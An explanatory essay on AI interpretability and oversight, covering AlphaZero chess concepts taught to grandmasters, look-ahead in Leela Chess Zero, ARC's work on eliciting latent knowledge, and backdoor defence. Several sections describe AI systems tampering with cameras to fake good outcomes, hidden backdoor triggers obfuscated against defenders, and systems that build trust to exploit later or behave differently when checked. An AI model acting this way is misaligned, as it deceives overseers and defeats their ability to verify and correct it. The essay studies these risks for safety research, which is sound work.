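The researchers compared the line that the search preferred with lines it rated lower. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights with one weight for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives the concept's score in a position. The score must be at least as high on the better line as on the worse one at every step:

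minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. Minimising the sum drives most weights to zero, so only the necessary units remain in the vector. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than nearby ones.

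The inequality also needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. In this invented example with three units, the better line has to score at least 1 point higher.

| Step | Activations, better line | Activations, worse line | Scores with v = (0, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 2 and 1 |

The second unit alone separates the lines at both steps, so the other two get a weight of zero. One of the AlphaZero layers the researchers used has 16,384 units.

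When a line was better because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also added worse lines that branch off a move or more later, which makes it harder for a meaningless vector to pass.

A vector that passes tracks AlphaZero's preferences, but only an intervention could show whether AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

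### Discarding concepts that are useless or already known

To find difficult ideas, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. A player with that lead is expected to score about 61 percent against the weaker one.

They then checked whether each concept could help another network. For each concept, they collected positions in which the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

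For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned the concept faster from examples of it than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of these examples, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training.

Last, the researchers filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions for each set of games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match.

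The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

The novelty test compares games, though, not what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new concepts may be closely related to known ones, and say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines and applies them.

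### The grandmasters' scores

Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds. They never described the concepts in words or told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

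| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before and 47 percent after. A correct solution meant AlphaZero's solution.

All four players improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

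Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their counts. Even if the gains and losses were as similar in size as the published totals allow, the standard error would be about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

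The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether players improved by learning a concept or through practice. After a dozen puzzles with surprising answers, a strong player may simply start looking for surprising moves. The researchers mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level are harder to influence this way because they already search for unobvious ideas. They also list overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as possible influences, and describe the study as a proof of concept.

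Their experiment with student networks included a comparison that the human study lacks. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or tested players on concepts they had not studied, though either would have taken more of the grandmasters' time. The comparison is more important because student networks trained on one concept's examples also improved on random positions. Some of what the networks learned was therefore more general than the concept, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

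### A bishop move and its explanation

In one of the published puzzles, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead, and its line continues like this:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6 |
| 10 | Bishop to e3 | Castles |
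| 11 | Knight captures on d4 | Pawn takes the knight |
| 12 | Queen takes the pawn | Knight to g4 |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes the bishop | |

After White's tenth move, the position is the same as it would have been after the grandmaster's move, with the bishop on e3 and Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

White then gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. Schut and colleagues explain that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White comes out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

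This is a good causal explanation, but the researchers wrote it. AlphaZero supplied the move and the line, and the concept vector is a list of weights that contains no reference to pawns or kings.

The published explanation for another puzzle on the same concept comes partly from the anonymous grandmaster. On move 21, White quietly moves the queen to d2. The grandmaster had missed the idea, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called it "a useful move as it stops Ne4 and protects f4". The grandmaster added that the queen would also be better placed if White later advanced a pawn to b4, and called playing for that advance "not natural". White's king is on b1, and players normally avoid advancing the pawns in front of their king.

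The grandmaster therefore worked out a purpose for the move from the line and years of chess experience. This explanation may be correct about the position even if it doesn't match the computation that led AlphaZero to the move. The player solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept, then two of four new ones after studying it.

Nobody has stated precisely what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may be incomplete, and it is broad enough to fit many other good plans. They also graphed how the concept relates to concepts people have already labelled. The graph links it to space and to recapturing pieces, which helps to place the idea but does not explain why it works.

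The grandmasters thus received a set of examples from AlphaZero that share a pattern. Chess teachers often work this way, giving students puzzles on one theme and letting them discover the idea. The grandmasters' situation resembles inheriting two fast wheels without a theory of why they are fast, except that the grandmasters also saw the next several moves and knew enough chess to interpret them.

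The method may be harder to use outside chess. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is useful there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. They also relied on the grandmasters' ability to recognise patterns in examples, and expect that other learners may need to be taught differently.

### What search adds to the network's first guess

A search gives part of the reason for a move by showing what happens after it and how the alternatives turn out. The grandmasters were shown the continuation AlphaZero chose, but they couldn't play their own move against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies, so that players can find out why AlphaZero didn't choose their solutions.

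Some looking ahead happens inside the network, before any search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off its search and used about 22,500 puzzles that its network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

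Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter before anyone has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a slightly altered position. Patching the landing square of White's second move in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough that a probability of 50 percent would fall to 13 percent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the landing square of the first move.

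They also found an attention head that carries information from that later landing square back to the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking just this connection would have lowered a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A probe predicted White's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it, but only in some positions. The researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and in most of them Black captured on the square White had just moved to. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

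In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the part of the network that selects moves, to see what it would have played at that stage. In thousands of puzzles, this selected the winning move at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles lead to checkmate.

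The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. In one forced checkmate, its final output gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8 percent. Blocking the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found lowered this to 1.0 percent, so even the original 5.8 percent depended on looking ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. Most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. When the researchers altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

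This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves should help even where a preference for safety was not the original problem. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements the preference and that they measured safety with another chess program's formulas.

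Playing safe is nevertheless a good example of a heuristic. In a tournament between layers, the network's last layer, where much of the overriding happens, raises its strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo. It helps greatly in ordinary games but hurts in certain rare positions. Someone who found only the look-ahead circuit would describe part of the mechanism correctly but predict the wrong move in a forgotten puzzle.

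Search usually corrects the error. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training data, it favoured the correct move in 99.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The search applies the network's own estimates of the outcome to the positions that follow each move. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate was already better after the correct move than after the one it chose.

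How much this explains depends on where the line ends. If it ends in a forced checkmate, a person can work through every reply and needs nothing more from the network. AlphaZero's bishop line ends on move 14, when White has only a knight and a bishop for the queen, but AlphaZero estimates that White is better. That estimate is a single number, so a player still has to work out why the position favors White.

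## Primality testing and sensor tampering: when a system cannot tell two causes apart

A player who doubts AlphaZero's estimate of a position can play on and see who wins. Many predictions are harder to check, because people learn the outcome only through cameras or other sensors, and a sensor can show a good outcome that never happened. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety mainly through theory, first asked how to make a system report whether a predicted outcome is real. A year later it asked whether the system has to contain that information.

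### A predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor uses a camera's images to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might produce a reassuring video only because someone has interfered with the camera.

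Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training such a system to report what the video leaves out. The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions about the diamond. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well there:

| Situation | Honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" | What a person watching would say |
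|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a theft | No | No |
| Someone has stolen it and faked the image | No | Yes |

The training examples cover only the first two rows. A reporter that has learned to predict what a person would say gets both right but fails on the third, which is the case people need it for.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, a fully capable system will reproduce them. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on trickier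 code, training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the engineer.

The second result holds for training methods that have no preference among equally capable systems. Real methods have an inductive bias, so an honest reporter could still be the more likely outcome. The theorem shows that feedback on answers cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but it does not cover methods that use the network's internals.

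Both works assume that the predictor contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not have predicted the faked image correctly without information about the faking. Friedl and colleagues define the system as having a causal model of its environment with the same variables that people use.

### A composite number that passes a test for primes

In 2022 Paul Christiano questioned this presumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime:

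1. Choose a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Find the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

With a = 2, the number 7 passes, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. A computer can run the test quickly even on very long numbers, without looking for factors.

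Primes always pass because of a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a. But a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
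| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

In the last row, if 17 does not divide a, then a¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. So does a⁵⁶⁰, because it equals (a¹⁶)³⁵, and a⁵⁶¹ therefore leaves the same remainder as a. If 17 does divide a, both remainders are zero. The same reasoning works for 3 and 11, because 2 and 10 also divide 560. All three primes therefore divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, so their product, 561, does too, and 561 passes the test.

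A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it through three separate coincidences, one for each of its prime factors. The test gives the same result in both cases, so the result can't be used to tell them apart.

A better test exists. When p is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1, p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so it divides one of the two brackets. The remainder of x must then be 1 or p − 1. The Miller–Rabin test looks for a number that breaks this rule. Since 560 = 16 × 35, it can start from 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

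| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below 561 with this property, so 561 is not prime. The number 67 also leads to the factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, 66 is divisible by 3 and 11, and 68 is divisible by 17.

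One standard way of computing 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring passes through these four remainders, so the Fermat test can produce the evidence that 561 is composite and still pass it. Someone who knew the rule about square roots could recognize that evidence in intermediate results that would otherwise look unremarkable, much as a probe reads a network's activations.

### From numbers to cameras

Christiano compares the two causes of a passed test with two causes of a reassuring prediction:

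| Primality | Sensors |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test passes | The predictor expects the cameras to show people who are safe |
| The number is prime | The people are safe |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
| A search for a number that passes and has some further property | A search for a plan that looks safe and achieves something difficult |

The danger arises in the last row. Of the numbers from 2 to 1,000, 169 pass the Fermat test for every a: the 168 primes and 561. A person who picks one of these at random will almost certainly get a prime. But if the person also wants the number to be above 100 and a multiple of 17, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561. A search for plans can go wrong in the same way if plans that keep people safe are rare and plans that only appear to are common.

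If the comparison holds, the predictor has no information about tampering that a reporter could extract. One could reply that a system that can't tell the difference isn't deceiving anybody. Christiano accepts that the situation would be extremely weird but warns against defining the problem away with a vague word such as "knowledge", since the people would be no safer.

### What follows if nothing can separate the causes

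The argument has three premises:

1. The most effective way to act is to train a powerful predictor and search for plans with good predicted results, or to train a network that does this internally.
2. Some plans get good predicted results through tampering, and the search will find them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* expects such plans to outnumber the good ones eventually if keeping people safe becomes harder and harder.
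3. No efficient procedure separates the two kinds of plan.

If all three are true, rewarding honest answers does not help, because gradient descent cannot find a reporter that doesn't exist, even with perfect labels for every training example. Interpretability fails too, because a researcher who understood the predictor in every other respect would still have no workable way to sort its plans. Debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, fails because the debaters would depend on the same opaque predictor. In that case the likely result is a weaker system rather than one that tampers, though Christiano thinks a large enough disadvantage could also be catastrophic, because less careful developers would pull ahead.

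The primality example supports only a weaker version of the third premise. An efficient way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers exists, but mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found one in the 1970s. If a procedure exists but training doesn't find it, interpretability research might still succeed, as the mathematicians did.

In 2022, Christiano knew of no true counterexample to the claim that different mechanisms can always be told apart. A counterexample would be a calculation with two clearly different causes of the same result and no known efficient way to tell which one was at work for a given input. He still put the chance at only about 20 percent that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

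One reason for his doubt is how much the claim would cover. It would apply to every possible computation, including those of number theory, and nobody has stated it precisely enough for others to attack it properly. Another is that calculations often reveal that a structure exists without revealing the structure. Suppose two workers, A and B, have to do one job each. Give each worker a random number for every job they can do and zero for every job they can't. The determinant of this table is:

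(A's number for job 1 × B's for job 2) − (A's number for job 2 × B's for job 1)

Each product stands for one way of assigning the jobs, and it is zero if that assignment is impossible. A nonzero determinant therefore proves that some assignment works, but it does not show which one. For a hundred workers, a computer can find the determinant quickly without listing the assignments.

Christiano also doubts that a program could automatically turn the Fermat test into a better one. Without using any facts about numbers, the program would have to find something about primes that people didn't discover until the 1970s. He chose this example because it looked the most hopeless, and wrote that solving it would make him considerably more optimistic.

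### Explaining the normal case

ARC's main hope was to tell causes apart by first explaining the ordinary one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using examples without tampering to find why the predictor usually expects to see the diamond. A program would then check whether the same reason applies to a new input. Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the image also stays the same, but that explanation no longer applies.

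A small test case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another is at (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled the 50 cells between them. In a new case, two separate gliders may happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are identical, so the method has to detect that the usual explanation is wrong without any difference in the readings.

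The explanation must be mechanistic, meaning it traces how the network's weights and inputs lead to the prediction. The explanation that training made the network match reality is true, but it fits a real image and a faked one equally well.

ARC calls an explanation of this kind, which is less strict than a proof, a heuristic argument. (Here "heuristic" describes a way of reasoning about a system, not a rule that the system follows.) A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating things as independent until someone points out a connection. For example, about one in 14 numbers near one million is prime. If the primality of n and n + 1 were independent, both would be prime in about one case in 190. In fact this never happens, because one of the two is always even. Pointing that out corrects the estimate and explains why it was wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes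 the belief behind this approach, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever a sound-looking estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that a better argument could include.

### Why finding an explanation might be affordable

If a program can check a proposed explanation, finding one becomes a search problem. ARC argues that this search might take no more computation than training the model did. For example, trying every possible model that fits into 20 bits takes about a million attempts. If the explanation of the best model also fits into 20 bits, trying every explanation of that size takes about another million. Real training improves a model in small steps, so each change to the model would have to require a change to the explanation that is no larger.

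An explanation of this kind would be for another program to use in checking new cases, not for people to read. For GPT-3, an older language model with 175 billion weights, ARC would accept an explanation that also contained 175 billion numbers. This requirement is much easier to meet than AI Frontiers' request for a single paragraph.

The Game of Life shows why "explanations are no larger than models" cannot be quite right. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often in the simulation, so a search that used as much computing power as the simulation should also find it. ARC calls the general claim plausible but has not proved it.

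### Facts that the network cannot explain

In 2025 David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a series of objections that ARC itself refers readers to. The one he finds most serious concerns facts whose causes lie outside the network. A language model that reads "Barack" continues with "Obama" because of American history, but its weights contain only the resulting association. Anyone explaining the model therefore has to take some facts as given. But if they can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, their explanation covers nothing that matters for safety.

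Pushing for deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but contains nothing that connects them. A search that rewards unified explanations might use its compute to rediscover gravity. The compute needed would then have no relation to the compute used in training, and the argument that explanations are feasible to extract would fail. Such a model is realistic, since the orbit network described earlier predicted well with at best a rough version of Newton's force.

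ARC responds by treating the network and the data differently. It now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to learn facts about the world from examples. The ARC researcher justifies this by noting that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool people, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. ARC also prefers simple facts. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a basic fact about the data.

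This gives a clearer answer than ARC had when Matolcsi wrote, but the researcher acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on the details. It also leaves another of Matolcsi's objections largely unanswered. People often explain events by saying that a competent person wanted them to happen, and any explanation of a world full of people and AI systems will need such steps. "A capable system is trying to make the camera show a diamond" correctly explains both the honest video and the faked one.

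### Hidden triggers

The question about distinct mechanisms has a version that mathematicians can settle. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
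2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the first on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then takes a vote of their answers on the suspect input. Small samples rarely include an answer that the attacker has changed, so the vote usually gives the original answer.

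Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random strings of bits, and ε is one in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the trigger reaches its leaf after 10 checks in the original tree and 15 in the altered one, then at least one in 2²⁵ inputs matches the trigger on every bit checked. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, which is far more disagreement than ε allows. The two numbers of checks must therefore add up to at least 40.

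A random input rarely needs 20 questions in the original tree, because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2²⁰, and 1,000 such leaves together receive fewer than one in 1,000. So the trigger almost always needs more than 20 questions in the altered tree. The defender can count the questions and raise the alarm at 20. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer and does not run the tree on any other input.

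If two widely held cryptographic assumptions are true, no defence that runs in a reasonable time works for programs in general. The attacker can obfuscate a program, scrambling it so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does, and the defender then does hardly better than chance.

This comes close to the counterexample that Christiano lacked in 2022. The scrambled program computes its answer one way on the trigger and another way on every other input, and no efficient observer can tell from the code and the input which way it is using. But anyone who watched the attacker at work can easily tell by comparing the input with the trigger. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

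### ARC's plans in 2026

Partly because of obfuscation, ARC no longer intends to rely on the finished network. The ARC researcher describes a plan to follow all of training, record each new structure as it enters the weights, and use that record to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. The estimate must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, because a network might behave well in every test and badly later.

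An example from number theory shows how strict this rule is. Suppose we score each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. If 60 of the 100 numbers we check score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of +0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from zero, because there is no known reason to favour either side, and changes only the contributions of the 100 checked numbers. Its estimate is 20/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

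ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling, and has launched a public contest to improve such methods. Trained networks are harder because training adds a lot of structure to them. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

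Work on the original idea, checking whether a good result came about for the normal reason, is mostly on hold. According to the same account, nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano's 2022 question therefore remains open for trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the organisation's executive director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within a year. These are one person's guesses about his own programme.

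### Three fallbacks

Christiano's ARC post also considers what people could do if the causes of a good sensor reading cannot be told apart. The first option is to make tampering harder than the task, by using many independent sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses. The sensors would only have to provide enough evidence to decide whether a particular set of readings might be false, rather than detect every problem, and people could reject anything doubtful. Christiano's main worry is that safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than systems that would tamper if they could.

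The second option requires sensors that no plan could corrupt by accident. Tampering would then take deliberate effort, and a planner that tampers might have to represent the difference between tampering and doing the task. A reporter could use that representation even if the predictor has none. But a planner might also find successful plans without representing why they succeed, as fielders, wheel builders and trained networks do. Christiano says he could not easily adapt the primality example to planners, though, so this may be a separate problem.

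The last option is to define what it means for a system to know what is going on, build methods that work for systems that meet the definition, and then test whether a given system meets it. The Fermat test works without describing the number's factors, but a predictor of camera images might need a detailed model of rooms, people and light. Christiano suggests that a model with that much internal structure may be incompatible with cases like 561.

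## Answers that can be checked but not explained

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for theorems that came to him in flashes of insight he couldn't explain. Other mathematicians have since proved most of them. In an online discussion of AI safety, Alex Zhu asked whether a system of people reasoning in explicit steps could know everything that an AI theorem prover with Ramanujan's kind of intuition knows. He accepted that people could check the prover's results step by step but doubted they could reproduce the intuition behind them.

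### What an overseer would have to know

Zhu was questioning a hope that Paul Christiano had tried to state precisely as "ascription universality". The definition compares A, a system that answers questions, with C, some computation such as a network that plays chess. People can ascribe beliefs to C in various ways, for example by inferring from its moves what it believes about the rules of chess. A is ascription universal if it is better informed than C, for every C and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. No fixed system could be better informed than arbitrarily large computations, so Christiano lets A have somewhat more computing power than C.

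Christiano defines "better informed" by which of the two an observer would trust. If A is better informed than C, an observer who hears that A puts some quantity at 70 and C puts it at 40 should expect about 70, whatever else they learn about the two sets of beliefs. A doesn't have to be closer to the truth on every question, because C will sometimes make a lucky guess.

A could be a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same with further copies, and so on. This is the system of explicit reasoners that Zhu had in mind.

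Christiano wanted universality so that people could oversee AI systems. If a system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow, people have to either approve it blindly or do without it. A universal overseer would know whatever the system knew about the design's consequences, including anything the system hadn't mentioned. This would also solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If the system planned to trick the overseer, people would have no reason to expect the plan to work.

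### Ramanujan and the house numbers

Zhu's first example of Ramanujan's insight was a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The puzzle is to find x.

The left-hand total is x(x − 1)/2, and the right-hand total is n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting them equal gives:

2x² = n(n + 1)

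Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 turns the right-hand side into a square, (2n + 1)², so:

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, u² − D·x² = 1, with u = 2n + 1 and D = 8. In any solution, u/x is slightly larger than √8, and the standard way to find such fractions is to write √8 as a continued fraction:

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …))))

Cutting it off after each 1 in the repeating pattern gives all the solutions in order:

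| u/x | Number of houses, n | House, x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/6 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/35 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/204 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/1189 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses is the right length, so the answer is house 204. The house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

Ramanujan said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem. One reply to Zhu was that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would then immediately think of continued fractions, especially with as much experience of them as Ramanujan had. On this view, his insight was a trained association, and other people can reconstruct the reasons for it.

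A second famous story supports this reply. When G. H. Hardy told his colleague Ramanujan about a taxi with a number he found dull, 1729, Ramanujan answered that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who studied the thousands of theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this fact down before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every step of his results.

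The answer, house 204, can be derived with explicit algebra, but Ramanujan may not have found it that way. The derivation was also easy to reconstruct because mathematicians already had a theory of Pell's equation. An AI prover might rely on associations for which nobody has a theory yet.

### The cost of understanding a method

Another participant in the discussion objected that understanding an opaque method may take far more computation than running it. Christiano had assumed that if C takes N steps, the overseer needs only some fixed multiple of N. But the overseer might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to see why it works. Suppose C takes a million steps and the overseer gets ten million. If understanding C takes N² steps, the overseer would need a trillion, 100,000 times as many as it gets.

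Christiano answered that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If an intuition about theorems produces only statements that people can test, the overseer can adopt it without an explanation. The overseer has to do more only when it also produces statements that nobody can test.

Even then, Christiano thinks the overseer can often generalise. "This method produces true statements" is a simpler hypothesis than "this method produces true statements only where I can check them", so success on the checkable cases is a reason to trust the others. This inference fails if the method is itself an agent that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. The overseer would then need to know what is going on inside the method, which its answers would not reveal.

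For such cases, Christiano hoped that the overseer could search for a translation between the method's internal quantities and facts about the world. He reasoned that a method that predicts well must already contain part of this translation, so finding the rest might not be much harder than finding the method. ARC later expressed a similar hope that finding explanations might not be much harder than training. Neither hope has been proved. Christiano wrote that opaque computations that "just work" worried him much more than systems that improve themselves by reasoning.

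Someone replying to the objection about resources suggested a weaker version, in which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand with the resources it has. That would be safer, but people couldn't use any method that works but takes too many resources to explain, possibly including Ramanujan's.

### Three grounds for accepting an answer

People who can't explain an answer can still accept it because they have checked it, because the system has usually been right before, or because they understand the system's method well enough to know when it works. These reasons fail in different circumstances.

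Checking an answer doesn't depend on where it came from. Anyone can multiply 3, 11 and 17 to confirm that they are factors of 561, even if a hostile machine supplied them. A proof also remains valid in situations that didn't occur in the system's training. Direct checks of the physical world are less secure, since a system with aims of its own might interfere with the cameras used for the check. It could also choose which correct answers to give, and checking each answer wouldn't reveal that choice.

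A track record is weaker evidence than a check of the answer itself. Suppose a mathematician checks 300 of a prover's answers and finds no mistakes. If the prover were wrong at least 1 percent of the time, the chance of finding none would be less than 5 percent, so the error rate is probably lower. But this holds only for questions like those 300. The mathematician most needs to rely on the record for questions that are too hard to check, and those may differ in ways that affect the error rate (a distribution shift). The record is also unreliable if the system has aims of its own and can tell when someone is checking.

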